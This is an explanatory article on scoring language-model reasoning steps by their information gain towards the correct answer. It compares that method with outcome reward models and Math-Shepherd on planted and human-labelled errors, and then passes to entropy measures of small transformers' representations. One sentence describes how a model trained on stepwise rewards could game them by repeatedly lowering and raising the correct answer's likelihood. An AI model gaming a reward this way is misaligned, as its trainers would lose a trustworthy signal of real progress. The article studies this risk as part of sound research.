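$$I(Y;X_j\mid X_{j-1}) = \mathbb{E}[\log p(Y\mid X_j)] - \mathbb{E}[\log p(Y\mid X_{j-1})].$$

It is enough for $X_j$ to make $X_{j-1}$ irrelevant to the answer. Without that condition, the difference of log probabilities equals

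$$I(Y;X_j\mid X_{j-1}) - I(Y;X_{j-1}\mid X_j),$$

where the second term is the information that the new state has lost. Suppose the answer is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, one state names it, and the next state records only whether it is even. The conditional mutual information is 0, but the difference of log probabilities is −1 bit. Ton and colleagues avoid this in practice by defining each state as the whole text so far.

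### The supervisor model

The true probabilities $p(Y\mid X_j)$ are unknown, so Ton and colleagues train a second language model, the supervisor, to predict the correct answer directly from a partial chain. They cut each solution after every step, then append a special separator token and the correct answer. A five-step solution gives six training examples, including one with only the prompt before the separator. They append the correct answer even when the chain ends in a wrong one, and nobody has to label the steps as right or wrong.

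Let $q$ be the supervisor's probabilities and $L_j = -\mathbb{E}[\log q(Y\mid X_j)]$ its cross-entropy loss on new problems after step $j$. The estimated information gain is

$$I(Y;X_j\mid X_{j-1}) \approx L_{j-1} - L_j.$$

To examine a single chain, they leave out the average. The *sample-wise* gain of a step is

$$\log q(y\mid x_j) - \log q(y\mid x_{j-1}).$$

This follows *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021), which scored single examples in a dataset by how much the input raised a model's log probability of the correct label. *ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) had already applied the idea to reasoning steps, but with the model's own answer as the target. When the target is the correct answer, a persuasive chain towards a wrong answer should score low. Ton and colleagues also expect a wrong step to score zero when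 the model still reaches the right answer.

The following table applies the sample-wise formula to their example. All the probabilities are invented.

| Earlier steps | New step | Probability of 50 before | Probability of 50 after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | u + v = 25 | 1/32 | 1/4 | 3 bits |
| u + v = 25 | z = 50 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1.58 bits |
| u + v = 25 | z = 52 | 1/4 | 1/8 | −1 bit |
| u + v = 25 | v + u = 25 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
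| None | u + v = 156 | 1/32 | 1/64 | −1 bit |
| u + v = 156 | z = 312 | 1/64 | 1/64 | 0 |

After "z = 50", the supervisor still gives other answers a combined probability of 1/4, as it might if it had been trained on chains whose last step is sometimes wrong. If the model doubles correctly in three cases out of four, and the probabilities shown apply in every case, the average gain of the doubling step is $0.75\times1.58 - 0.25\times1 = 0.94$ bits.

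The gains along a chain add up to the total change in log probability from the prompt to the last step. For the correct chain this is $3 + 1.58 = 4.58$ bits. Splitting the same text into more steps divides this total differently but does not increase it.

The estimator also departs from the theory by adjusting for answer length. The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, but Ton and colleagues divide this sum by the number of tokens, so a gain of 2 bits on a four-token answer counts as 0.5 bits per token. When answers differ in length, the average of these per-token gains is not proportional to the conditional mutual information.

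### Why an unlimited predictor gains nothing

The arithmetic example has a more serious problem. The prompt already determines the answer, so a predictor with unlimited computing power would give 50 a probability of 1 before reading any reasoning. Then $H(Y\mid X_0) = 0$, and no step can reduce the uncertainty further. The true conditional mutual information is therefore zero at every step, so the theorem's conclusion holds for a model that adds perfectly as well as for the model that cannot add.

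The problem also arises when the prompt leaves the answer open. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026), a paper on diagnosing misconceptions in school algebra, considers a model that tries to infer a pupil's misconception from a question and the pupil's answer. Several misconceptions may fit the same answer. If a fixed model writes a chain $C$ using only the prompt and random sampling that is independent of the target, then

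$$I(Y;C\mid X_0) = 0.$$

This total is the sum of the gains from the individual steps, each conditional on the prompt and the steps before it. None of these gains can be negative, so all must be zero. Only new evidence, such as another response from the pupil, can add information in Shannon's sense.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) attributes the general puzzle, that computation seems unable to create information, to the assumption of an observer with unlimited computing power. A supervisor is limited, and this is why its measurements can be informative. Let $E_j$ be the KL divergence term in its cross-entropy loss after step $j$. Then

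$$L_{j-1} - L_j = I(Y;X_j\mid X_{j-1}) + (E_{j-1} - E_j).$$

When the first term on the right is zero, the measured gain is entirely a reduction in the supervisor's error. The method then estimates an increase in usable information, which is reasonable to measure. For example, writing "u + v = 25" adds no fact beyond those in the prompt, but the supervisor no longer has to do the addition.

This interpretation makes estimation easier in principle. Xu and colleagues proved that, for predictors with limited complexity and bounded log probabilities, the error in estimated usable information typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ samples. The guarantee may be too loose to help with a supervisor as large as a language model.

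Under this interpretation, the results also depend on the choice of supervisor. A correct step provides almost no gain for a supervisor that can solve the problem from the prompt alone, and none for one too weak to use the step. A low gain therefore does not necessarily mean that the step is bad. Comparisons between steps are most informative when the problem is hard for the supervisor but the supervisor can use a correct partial solution.

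Ton and colleagues do not address this problem in their appendices. Their assumptions concern ordinary statistical independence, which puts no limit on computation, so their proof does not carry over to usable information. Extending the proof would require a separate argument that a failed step, and everything after it, leaves the correct answer just as hard for the supervisor to predict.

### Wrong steps that help

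A worked solution in one of their appendices suggests that such an argument would often fail. The prompt gives $x = 51{,}290$ and $y = 90{,}718$ and asks for $3x$, $2y$ and $3x + 2y$. The model writes 153,770, then 181,436, then 335,206. The correct total is 335,306. The first step is wrong because $3x$ is 153,870, but the model adds its two earlier results correctly.

The wrong value of $3x$ is only 100 too low, so it could still help a limited supervisor predict most of the digits of the total. The value of $2y$ is correct and useful, although it comes after the error. The last step gives a total that is wrong in only one digit. By the theorem, all three steps should have zero gain if the first multiplication were unidentifiable, but all three could have positive gains for a supervisor that struggles with long sums.

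Consistent errors cause a similar problem. If a model always adds 1 too many to its sums, a supervisor trained on its chains can learn to subtract 1, which makes the wrong sum as useful as the right one. The method is better suited to errors that destroy the relation between a step and the correct answer, such as replacing a result with a random number.

### Zero and negative scores

True conditional mutual information is never negative. Xu and colleagues proved that usable information is also never negative if the class of predictors satisfies a condition they call *optional ignorance*. This condition requires that, for any prediction a member of the class can make, the class also contains a member that makes the same prediction whatever the input. Extra information then never forces a predictor to do worse. For the gain from one more reasoning step, the corresponding condition is that the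 class includes predictors that ignore the new step and keep using the earlier text.

A trained supervisor can still produce negative estimates of information gain. It may not be the best predictor in its class, and the same supervisor has to handle chains of every length. If it learns to rely on the latest number, a wrong number can increase its average loss. Estimates from a small sample can also fall below zero by chance.

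Sample-wise gains can be negative even for a perfect predictor, because only their average over all chains has to be non-negative. In the table, "z = 52" lowers the probability of 50 and has a gain of −1 bit, while the average gain of the doubling step is 0.94 bits. Averaging only over chains in which the doubling went wrong would give −1 bit, which is consistent with a non-negative average over all chains.

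Ethayarajh and colleagues similarly point out that the average score on a subset of data is not that subset's usable information, because the predictor was trained for the whole distribution. Ton and colleagues score multiplication in word problems by averaging over the chains that contain a multiplication. The result is useful for comparing operations under one supervisor, but it is not the conditional mutual information of multiplication.

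A correct step can also score zero. In the table, "v + u = 25" is true but redundant, since the sum is already there. A single gain score cannot distinguish a harmless repetition like this from an error, so Prasad and colleagues score correctness and informativeness separately. For correctness, they check whether each conclusion follows from its premises and whether it contradicts earlier information. Their informativeness score is the gain towards the model's answer, which is low for a correct repetition.

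Each step's score also depends on the order of the steps. When two steps contain the same information, the earlier one gets all the credit. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* instead conditions each step on all the others, so two identical steps both score zero, even if the answer depends on what they contain.

### Dead ends and backtracking

Models trained for long reasoning often try an approach, abandon it and return to an earlier point. Ton and colleagues discuss this in their last theoretical appendix. They represent a detour through an unproductive step $Z$ as

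$$X_0 \to \dots \to X_t \to Z \to X_t \to X_{t+1} \to \dots \to Y.$$

They assume $Z$ is independent of the answer given $X_t$, and conclude that its gain will be "zero or negative". Under that assumption, the true conditional mutual information is zero, and only estimates or sample-wise values can be negative. They expect positive gains again once the model returns to the productive path.

The appendix distinguishes such detours from unidentifiable steps, which are necessary for the solution but which no sequence of the model's learned tasks can perform. A model that takes a detour and recovers already had the required abilities. In principle, the pattern of gains separates the two cases, because the theorem rules out any positive gain after an unidentifiable step. The example with $3x$ and $2y$ shows how usable information can make the two cases harder to tell apart.

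The notation also hides a difficulty by returning the chain to exactly the same state $X_t$, as if the detour had been erased. In a real chain of thought, the text of the detour remains, so the next state contains both $X_t$ and $Z$. The identity for information gain requires this accumulation. The supervisor's input therefore still includes the abandoned attempt, which may hurt or help its predictions.

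An abandoned attempt can be informative. If a problem has four candidate answers and the model tries one and finds that it fails, three remain. A limited supervisor that could not rule out that candidate on its own may then give the correct answer a higher probability. Whether an abandoned attempt has zero information gain depends on what it ruled out, so $Z$ and $Y$ cannot be independent for every such attempt.

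### Becoming certain and becoming correct

*Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) defines the gain of a step as the drop in the conditional entropy of the answer. This is the same quantity that Ton and colleagues define if it is computed with true probabilities, but if it is computed with a model's own probabilities, a drop in entropy shows only that the model has become more certain. Suppose the correct answer is 50, and a model gives the answers 50 and 52 a probability of 0.5 each. If another step changes these probabilities to 0.03 and 0.97, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.19 bits, while the surprise of the correct answer rises from 1 bit to 5.06 bits.

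Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, make this distinction the basis of an objection to earlier work. Let $\delta_k$ be the drop in the entropy of the model's predicted answer at step $k$, and $\Delta^*_k$ the increase in the log probability of the correct answers. They prove that a positive $\delta_k$ does not guarantee a positive $\Delta^*_k$, even on average. The two are aligned if

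$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^*_k \mid \delta_k > 0] \ge \varepsilon_k > 0,$$

which means that steps that make the model more certain also raise the log probability of a correct answer on average. They argue that ordinary pretraining gives no particular reason to expect this, because it rewards predictable text whether or not the text is correct. Training on correct solutions, or with rewards for correct answers, does give such a reason. In their experiments, falling entropy and rising probability of the correct answer were generally more closely aligned in instruction-tuned models than in base models, although they did not test the condition directly at every step.

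Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues criticise Ton and colleagues for assuming a connection between intermediate steps and the correct answer without deriving it from how models are trained. The objection applies to the premise that every correct step should make the correct answer easier to predict. Redundant steps are a clear exception to this premise. The objection does not affect the estimator, which scores the correct answer directly and penalises a supervisor that becomes confident in a wrong one.

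The supervisor is also a separate model from the one that wrote the chain, so its success, like a probe's, does not show that the original model used the same information. The original model may have computed the answer internally and might have reached it without writing the step.

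## Information gain tested on reasoning with known errors

A low information gain does not prove that a step is wrong, so only experiments can show how well the method finds errors. Ton and colleagues ran four experiments on reasoning chains with known errors. They planted the errors in two experiments, checked a model's arithmetic in another, and used errors marked by people in the last. They compared information gain with two other methods that also need only questions and correct final answers.

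### Two methods that judge a step by the final answer

An **outcome reward model** is a classifier that reads a partial chain and estimates the probability that the chain will end in the right answer. It is trained on chains labelled only by whether the final answer was correct. If the estimate falls sharply after a step, the method marks that step as wrong.

**Math-Shepherd**, which Peiyi Wang and co-workers introduced in 2023, scores a step by having a model called the completer continue the solution from that step several times. The score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Scoring every step of a wrong solution this way takes many continuations. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a successor called OmegaPRM, which tests only some of the steps by using binary search to find the first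 wrong one.

Both methods measure a chain's potential to reach the correct answer, rather than whether its latest step is correct. Suppose a model has correctly written "u + v = 25" and must now double 25, but usually fails at doubling. An outcome reward model that has learned this gives the chain a low probability of success, and most of Math-Shepherd's continuations fail. The information gain is still high, because 25 makes the correct answer, 50, easier to predict. *DuaShepherd* (2025) trains one reward model for correctness, using human markings, and another for potential, using Math-Shepherd data, then combines them.

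Ton and colleagues used the same model to write each chain and to complete it, so that Math-Shepherd would not have the help of a more capable model. A completer that could reliably double a number would give the correct step a high score, so some of Math-Shepherd's failures in these experiments result from this choice.

Each method flags an individual step as wrong when the step's score falls below a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of wrong steps that the method flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of correct steps that it flags.

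### Planted errors in a sequence of vector operations

In the first experiment, a program generated the chains. Each starts with five whole numbers and applies five operations in a fixed order. For example:

1. Swapping neighbouring entries turns (83, 48, 14, 98, 25) into (48, 83, 98, 14, 25).
2. Replacing the first three entries with running totals and swapping the last two gives (48, 131, 229, 25, 14).
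3. Reversing the first three entries and replacing the last with the sum of the last two gives (229, 131, 48, 25, 39).
4. Sorting the entries and multiplying certain pairs gives (1872, 3275, 5725, 2304, 229).
5. Taking differences and rearranging gives the answer, (1403, 5725, 2304, 2075, 1872).

Ton and colleagues simulated five faulty models, each of which makes errors at only one of the five steps. A wrong step either shuffles the vector or adds a random number between 10 and 99 to every entry. Four of the models make the error at random, half of the time. The model that fails at step 3 does so exactly when a particular entry of the vector after step 2 is above 150. For each simulated model, Ton and colleagues trained a separate supervisor from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

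On chains with a wrong final answer, the average information gain was positive up to the faulty step and negative at that step for all five simulated models. The other two methods, the outcome reward model and Math-Shepherd, also located the random errors, but they failed on the model whose error at step 3 depends on the output of step 2. The outcome reward model can detect after step 2 whether the entry is above 150, so its estimate drops there and it marks a correct step as faulty. Math-Shepherd's completer makes the same error whenever the entry is above 150, so on those chains all continuations fail from every starting point, and the score is zero throughout and doesn't show where the chain went wrong.

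The table gives the results for classifying single steps of this model.

| Method | Accuracy | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Outcome reward model | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Math-Shepherd | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Math-Shepherd flagged every step as wrong, so its accuracy of 0.60 is just the share of wrong steps in the test. The outcome reward model caught as many wrong steps as information gain did, but it also flagged more than half of the correct ones.

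This experiment shows that predictable errors can mislead both rival methods and that information gain can avoid the problem. The test is otherwise easy, because shuffling and random noise are the kind of error that information gain handles best.

### Sums that Llama-3-8B gets wrong

The second experiment used a real model's mistakes. Ton and colleagues showed Llama-3-8B two worked examples, then gave it two whole numbers below 100,000, $x$ and $y$, and asked for $3x$, $2y$ and $3x + 2y$. The supervisor was another copy of Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. For Math-Shepherd, they generated ten continuations from each step.

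| | $3x$ | $2y$ | $3x + 2y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B's accuracy | 80% | 98% | 42% |
| Information gain | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.027 |
| Outcome reward model: probability of success | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Math-Shepherd: share of correct continuations | 0.068 | 0.059 | 0.00069 |

The model mostly failed at the final addition, and mostly when one number was large and the other small. The outcome reward model could therefore predict failure from $x$ and $y$ alone. Its estimate was the same after every step, so it could not show which step failed. Math-Shepherd's completer was likely to fail on the same pairs of numbers, even when it started from correct values of $3x$ and $2y$. Information gain was much lower at the addition than at the earlier steps.

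Information gain classified single steps with an accuracy of 0.76. It flagged about half of the wrong steps and only 2 per cent of the correct ones. Math-Shepherd flagged 99 per cent of the wrong steps, but also 86 per cent of the correct ones. The accuracy of both comparison methods was only slightly above 0.5.

A step can have a low average gain even if the model usually gets it right. The model is much more reliable at $2y$ than at $3x$, yet $2y$ has only about a third of the average gain, probably because the supervisor can double a number by itself and being given the result helps it little. Likewise, if the supervisor can already add $3x$ and $2y$, even a correct total would have a gain near zero.

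Separate averages for correct and wrong totals would settle this. The published averages probably cover only chains with wrong final answers, as in the vector experiment. Llama-3-8B gets the total right 42 per cent of the time, so if the averages covered all chains, far more than 6 or 7 per cent of the continuations should have succeeded.

The test on single steps compares right steps with wrong ones, but the errors are so concentrated at the addition that a method could do well by recognising a step's position. Given the model's accuracy at each step, a rule that marks every addition as wrong and every other step as right would be correct for 79 per cent of steps. This figure is not strictly comparable with 0.76, because the test may have used a different mix of steps, but it still means that the experiment gives limited evidence that information gain can distinguish a correct sum from a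 wrong one.

Only 1.2 per cent of the chains had a wrong intermediate result but a correct total, so the experiment could not test how information gain handles such chains.

### Word problems in which multiplication always fails

The third experiment used GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. Ton and colleagues had GPT-4 solve the problems and label each step as addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. GPT-4 then rewrote every solution that contained a multiplication so that the multiplication and the final answer were wrong.

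In one example, Julie is reading a 120-page book. She read 12 pages yesterday and twice as many today, and wants to read half of the remaining pages tomorrow. The altered solution gives $12\times2$ as 46, adds 12 to get 58, subtracts that from 120 to get 62, and halves that to get 31 instead of the correct answer, 42.

They then selected solutions so that every wrong one contained both multiplication and subtraction, and no correct one contained either. From the final answers alone, the two operations seem equally likely to be causing the errors, even though every subtraction is done correctly.

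| Method | Addition | Multiplication | Division | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.99 | 0.026 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Outcome reward model | 0.46 | 0.024 | 0.38 | 0.013 |

The outcome reward model learned the planted correlation and gave subtraction an even lower probability of success than multiplication. Information gain singled out multiplication, so it clearly succeeded at the level of whole operations. This helps when deciding what skill a model needs to practise.

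The results for single steps were much worse. When Ton and colleagues classified the multiplications and subtractions in each solution, information gain had an accuracy of 0.72. It correctly flagged 95% of the multiplications but also wrongly flagged 62% of the subtractions. The outcome reward model flagged every multiplication and subtraction, which gave it an accuracy of 0.58.

The theorem may explain the false positives. Julie's subtraction, $120 - 58 = 62$, is correct arithmetic on a wrong number. It comes after the failed step, so its information gain should be zero, and a method that follows the theory should flag it. Someone who checks only the subtraction would call it correct. The method and the label therefore use different definitions of a wrong step, and a better supervisor would not resolve this difference.

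Subtraction's average gain of 1.06 is harder to explain. Some subtractions may come before the multiplication, where the theorem allows a positive gain. Others may use wrong numbers that are close enough to the right ones to help the supervisor. In either case, the average can be above 1 even if many steps have gains near zero, so a good score for an operation does not mean that the method can evaluate each instance of it.

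Ton and colleagues left Math-Shepherd out of this experiment. They argue that it would fail trivially, because a completer that cannot multiply never reaches the right answer to a problem that requires multiplication. That is fair for a completer with the same fault, but the experiment did not test Math-Shepherd with a completer that can multiply, which is easy to obtain for school mathematics.

### Solutions marked by people

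The last experiment used PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset of step-by-step solutions to competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and people labelled each step. They labelled correct and reasonable steps as positive, incorrect or unreasonable ones as negative, and ambiguous ones as neutral. A neutral step may be subtly misleading, or technically valid but poor.

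The average information gain was 0.168 for positive steps, 0.058 for negative steps and −0.011 for neutral ones. The outcome reward model's average probability of success was almost the same for all three, at 0.744, 0.734 and 0.745. The difference in information gain between positive and negative steps is the best evidence in the paper that information gain is related to correctness in ordinary model output, since nobody planted these errors or designed the data to make a competing method fail.

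However, the negative steps still had a positive average gain. If each were a failed step in the theorem's sense, the average would be zero. Many wrong steps in real solutions evidently contain something useful, such as a sensible plan with a mistake in it. Neutral steps scored lower than negative ones, although many contain no error. Information gain appears to measure progress towards the answer, which is related to correctness but not the same thing.

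To classify single steps, Ton and colleagues left out the neutral ones and used equal numbers of positive and negative steps.

| Method | Accuracy | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Outcome reward model | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.18 |

Information gain flagged more of the wrong steps than the outcome reward model did, but also about twice as many of the correct ones. Which method is more accurate depends on how common errors are. If 100 of 1,000 steps were wrong, information gain would flag 84 wrong steps and 333 correct ones at these rates, while the outcome reward model would flag 55 wrong steps and 162 correct ones. The outcome reward model would be more accurate, at 79 per cent against 65. With these thresholds, information gain is more accurate only if more than about 40 per cent of the steps are wrong.

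Both rates depend on the threshold, so showing that the outcome reward model is the better detector would require a comparison across all thresholds. But the published figures do not support Ton and colleagues' claim, in a summary for general readers, that the information-gain method "can pinpoint exactly where AI reasoning goes wrong".

Choosing the threshold also requires some labelled steps. Ton and colleagues trained the supervisor without step labels, but to choose the best threshold for each method, they had to know which steps were wrong in a separate set of data. Averages over whole groups of steps need no threshold, but comparing operations still requires sorting the steps by operation, which GPT-4 did in the GSM8K experiment.

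Math-Shepherd is also missing from this experiment, because the version of GPT-4 that wrote the solutions is not public and could not serve as the completer. Of the four experiments, only the two on artificial arithmetic compare all three methods, and in both the completer has the same fault that Math-Shepherd is supposed to find.

### Replacing the trained supervisor

Ton and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is the cost of training a supervisor, and they suggest putting examples in an existing model's prompt instead. Several later studies go further and use an existing model without training it for that role.

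*CoME* (2026), a paper on agents that operate mobile devices, compares a trained and an untrained model for computing the reward for a stage of reasoning. The reward is the amount by which that stage makes the correct action easier to predict. Its accuracy was 84.68 per cent with the trained model and 82.24 per cent with the untrained one. The agent chose the correct action in 66.98 per cent of cases with the trained model and 66.64 per cent with the untrained one. If these figures carry over to mathematics, training the model that computes the reward adds little.

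Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, also use an untrained model, and they change the formula. For a question $q$, a step $s_i$, the correct answer $a$ and $M$ wrong answers $\tilde a_1,\dots,\tilde a_M$, the score is

$$r_i = \log\frac{p(a\mid q,s_i)}{p(a\mid q)} - \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde a_m\mid q,s_i)}{p(\tilde a_m\mid q)}.$$

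A step scores 2 bits if it doubles the probability of the correct answer and halves that of each wrong answer, and 0 if it doubles them all. Subtracting the change for wrong answers removes effects unrelated to correctness, such as a step making the model more likely to state a number next. This correction matters more for an untrained model than for a supervisor that has learned to answer immediately. Lee and colleagues sample four wrong answers from the model itself, and if it produces too few, they make the rest by editing the correct answer.

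As written, the formula compares the step with the question but not with the earlier steps. A repeated step can therefore receive its full score again, whereas in Ton and colleagues' version the repetition scores zero.

Lee and colleagues interpret the score as an approximation to the Jeffreys divergence, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the answer distributions with and without the step. That interpretation can hold only for good steps, because the divergence is never negative and the scores ranged from about −3 to 3. Their derivation also assumes that the model is nearly certain of the correct answer after reading the step, but a wrong step usually makes the model less certain of it.

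*IG-Search* (2026) uses a different correction for models that look up documents while they reason. It compares the log probability of the correct answer given the retrieved documents with its average given random documents. This controls for the effect of adding any text. The paper calls the result information gain but notes that it is not information gain in Shannon's sense.

### Comparisons with newer step-level methods

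Lee and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between information gain and Math-Shepherd's approach on ordinary mathematics problems. They used Qwen3-8B-Base and their formula to score the steps of 80,000 solutions from the Math-Shepherd dataset. They then scored the same solutions by Monte Carlo estimation, the general name for counting correct continuations, with eight continuations per step. They used each set of scores to train a *process reward model*, which judges individual steps without seeing the correct answer.

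The information-based scores took 84 per cent less time to compute and required 98 per cent fewer generated tokens. Reward models trained on them had an AUC of 0.765, nearly the same as the 0.759 achieved with Monte Carlo estimation. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The difference was large on *PRMBench* (2025), which tests for many kinds of reasoning error. The models scored 58.8 with the information-based scores and 38.8 with Monte Carlo estimation.

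They also compared their scores with process advantage verifiers, which reward a step for raising the share of successful continuations. This method is closer to information gain because it measures the change a step makes. It scored 49.6 on PRMBench and took 17 per cent longer than plain Monte Carlo estimation.

These results suggest that information gain is at least as good a source of training labels as counting continuations, and takes much less computation. They do not show that it is accurate for single steps, because a reward model trained on tens of thousands of noisy labels can average out much of the noise, which someone looking for the error in one solution cannot do. Lee and colleagues found the scores for early steps particularly noisy, because the model is still far from an answer. A mixed version that uses Monte Carlo estimation for the first step raised the PRMBench score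 to 60.7, but cut the time needed by only 70 per cent.

Monte Carlo labels have known faults besides those that Ton and colleagues found. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that a step's label depends on which model completes the solution, although the step's correctness should not. If that model corrects an earlier error, the wrong step gets a high score, which is the reverse of the false alarms in Ton and colleagues' experiments. The paper's method corrects such labels and allows for noise in training, which raises the average F1 score by up to 27 percentage points. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right.

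Better training can also get more out of Monte Carlo labels. *StepWiser* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a judge, with step-level signals from Monte Carlo estimation. On ProcessBench, a set of about 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first wrong step, the judge outperforms earlier ones trained by reinforcement learning. Ton and colleagues' comparison uses Math-Shepherd's scores directly, so it does not extend to the reward models that others now build from such scores.

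Other researchers use information gain to train the reasoning model itself. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) computes the gain from the model being trained and rewards a step only if it raises the likelihood of the correct answer to a new high. If every rise were rewarded and falls were ignored, a model could collect rewards by repeatedly lowering and raising that likelihood. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) applies a similar measure to medical questions, averaging the improvement in the perplexity of the correct answer over all steps. If each improvement is a plain difference between neighbouring steps, the average is the total improvement divided by the number of steps. A longer chain then scores lower than a shorter one with the same total improvement, regardless of the quality of its steps.

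### Falling entropy is a poor substitute

All these measures require the correct answer. In *InfoDensity*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a more convenient measure based only on the model's own uncertainty. For each step in solutions from ProcessBench, they averaged the entropy of the model's next-token distributions over the step's tokens, then subtracted this average from the previous step's. A positive difference means the model became more certain of what to write.

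In five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, this difference barely distinguished correct steps from the first wrong step, with an AUC between 0.49 and 0.53 (0.5 is chance). Wei and colleagues cite Ton and colleagues as an inspiration, but they used the entropy of the next token rather than uncertainty about the answer. A model can assign high probability to its next word while it copies out a mistake, so their result is not evidence against information gain.

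Measuring entropy over possible answers would not solve the problem either, as a small example from Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues shows. A model gives the correct answer and a wrong one a probability of 0.5 each. Its next step is equally likely to raise the correct answer's probability to 0.9 or lower it to 0.1. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits in both cases, but the log probability of the correct answer rises by 0.85 bits in the first case and falls by 2.32 bits in the second, an average loss of 0.74 bits.

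Entropy was more informative over whole solutions. Wei and colleagues found that in all five models, average entropy fell lower by the end of correct solutions than by the end of incorrect ones, although it fell less in the two Qwen3 models on some of the problems. This difference may help to choose between finished solutions, but it does not show where an error is within one.

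## Small transformers trained to study how representations are structured

To study how small models organise their representations, Conklin and Smith treat the mapping from sentences to vectors as a kind of language. A human language maps meanings to words with a mix of regularity and variation. English speakers usually call a dog a "dog", but may choose "pup" or "mutt" to suit the context. In the analogy, sentences correspond to meanings and vectors to words. A perfectly regular model would give a token the same vector in every sentence, and a maximally varied one would give it an unrelated vector each time.

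Instead of training a probe, Conklin and Smith count where the vectors lie, which is fast enough to repeat throughout training.

### From vectors to entropy

The estimator treats each dimension of the vectors separately:

1. Take the smallest and largest values that occur in the dimension, and divide the range between them into $N$ bins of equal width.
2. Count the share of vectors that fall into each bin.
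3. Compute the entropy of these shares and add the Miller–Madow correction for small samples.
4. Average the results over all dimensions.

For a set of vectors $V$ with dimensions $D$, and with $p_{dn}$ for the share of vectors in bin $n$ of dimension $d$, the estimate before correction is

$$H_{dw}(V) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\sum_{n=1}^{N} -p_{dn}\log p_{dn}.$$

The subscript stands for "dimension-wise". Conklin and Smith then rescale the result so that 1 means an even spread over the bins and 0 means that every vector falls into the same bin. Averaging over dimensions avoids counting combinations of bins. They do not state the number of bins, although the estimate depends on it.

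### Four measures of structure

Let $Y$ be the list of vectors for every token in every sentence, and let $S$ be a set of labels for those tokens. Conklin and Smith use three sets of labels: the tokens themselves, their parts of speech, and bigrams (pairs of neighbouring tokens). We write $Y\mid\ell$ for the vectors with the label $\ell$.

**Information** is the entropy of all the vectors together, $H_{dw}(Y)$. When it falls, Conklin and Smith say that the model has compressed its representations.

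**Variation** is the average entropy of the vectors that share a label:

$$\text{variation}(Y,S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\ell\in S} H_{dw}(Y\mid\ell).$$

For token labels, it is 0 if each token always has the same vector.

**Regularity** is the average reduction in entropy from knowing the label:

$$\text{regularity}(Y,S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\ell\in S}\big[H_{dw}(Y) - H_{dw}(Y\mid\ell)\big].$$

**Disentanglement** is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the vectors with one label and the vectors with any other label in the set, averaged over the labels:

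$$\text{disentanglement}(Y,S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\ell\in S} JSD\big(P(Y\mid\ell),\,P(Y\mid S\setminus\ell)\big).$$

It approaches 1 when every label has a region of the space to itself.

By these formulas, information is the sum of variation and regularity. Variation and regularity can therefore rise together, but only if information rises too.

### An example with two words and one dimension

Suppose the words "film" and "director" each occur four times, and the vectors have a single dimension with four bins.

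| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "film" | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "director" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both words | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Leaving out the correction, the eight vectors together have an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four bins, so information is 1. Each word alone has an entropy of $0.5\times1 + 0.25\times2 + 0.25\times2 = 1.5$ bits, so variation is $1.5/2 = 0.75$. Regularity is the difference between these entropies, 0.5 bits, divided by the 2-bit maximum, which gives 0.25. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two words is the entropy of their average distribution minus their average entropy, which is $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$ bits.

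Now suppose that further training moves every "film" into bin 1 and every "director" into bin 4. The entropy of all the vectors falls to 1 bit, so information drops to 0.5. Variation falls to 0, regularity rises to 0.5 and disentanglement rises to 1. The representations have compressed, yet the dimension now identifies the word perfectly, so compression in this sense can accompany a gain in information about the input.

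### The models and their tasks

Conklin and Smith trained small transformers from scratch. Each has a two-layer encoder, which turns a sentence into vectors, and a one-layer decoder, which generates the output from those vectors. The researchers compared vectors of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions, and trained each model with ten random seeds, which set the starting weights. They measured the encoder's vectors for the whole training set.

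The task is semantic parsing, which means translating a sentence into a formal expression of its meaning. The sentences come from two datasets, each with a test set designed to differ from the training data.

The first, SLOG, has 32,755 training examples and 17,000 test examples in 17 categories, according to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026). Some categories have more deeply nested phrases than the training sentences. Others put a modifier in a new position, such as on the subject of a sentence instead of the object.

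The second dataset is CFQ, from *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019). Given a question about films, people or companies, a model must produce a database query that would answer it. A program generated the questions from a fixed set of rules, so the researchers knew which rules each question combines. If a model trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", a suitable test question is "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", which combines familiar parts in a new way.

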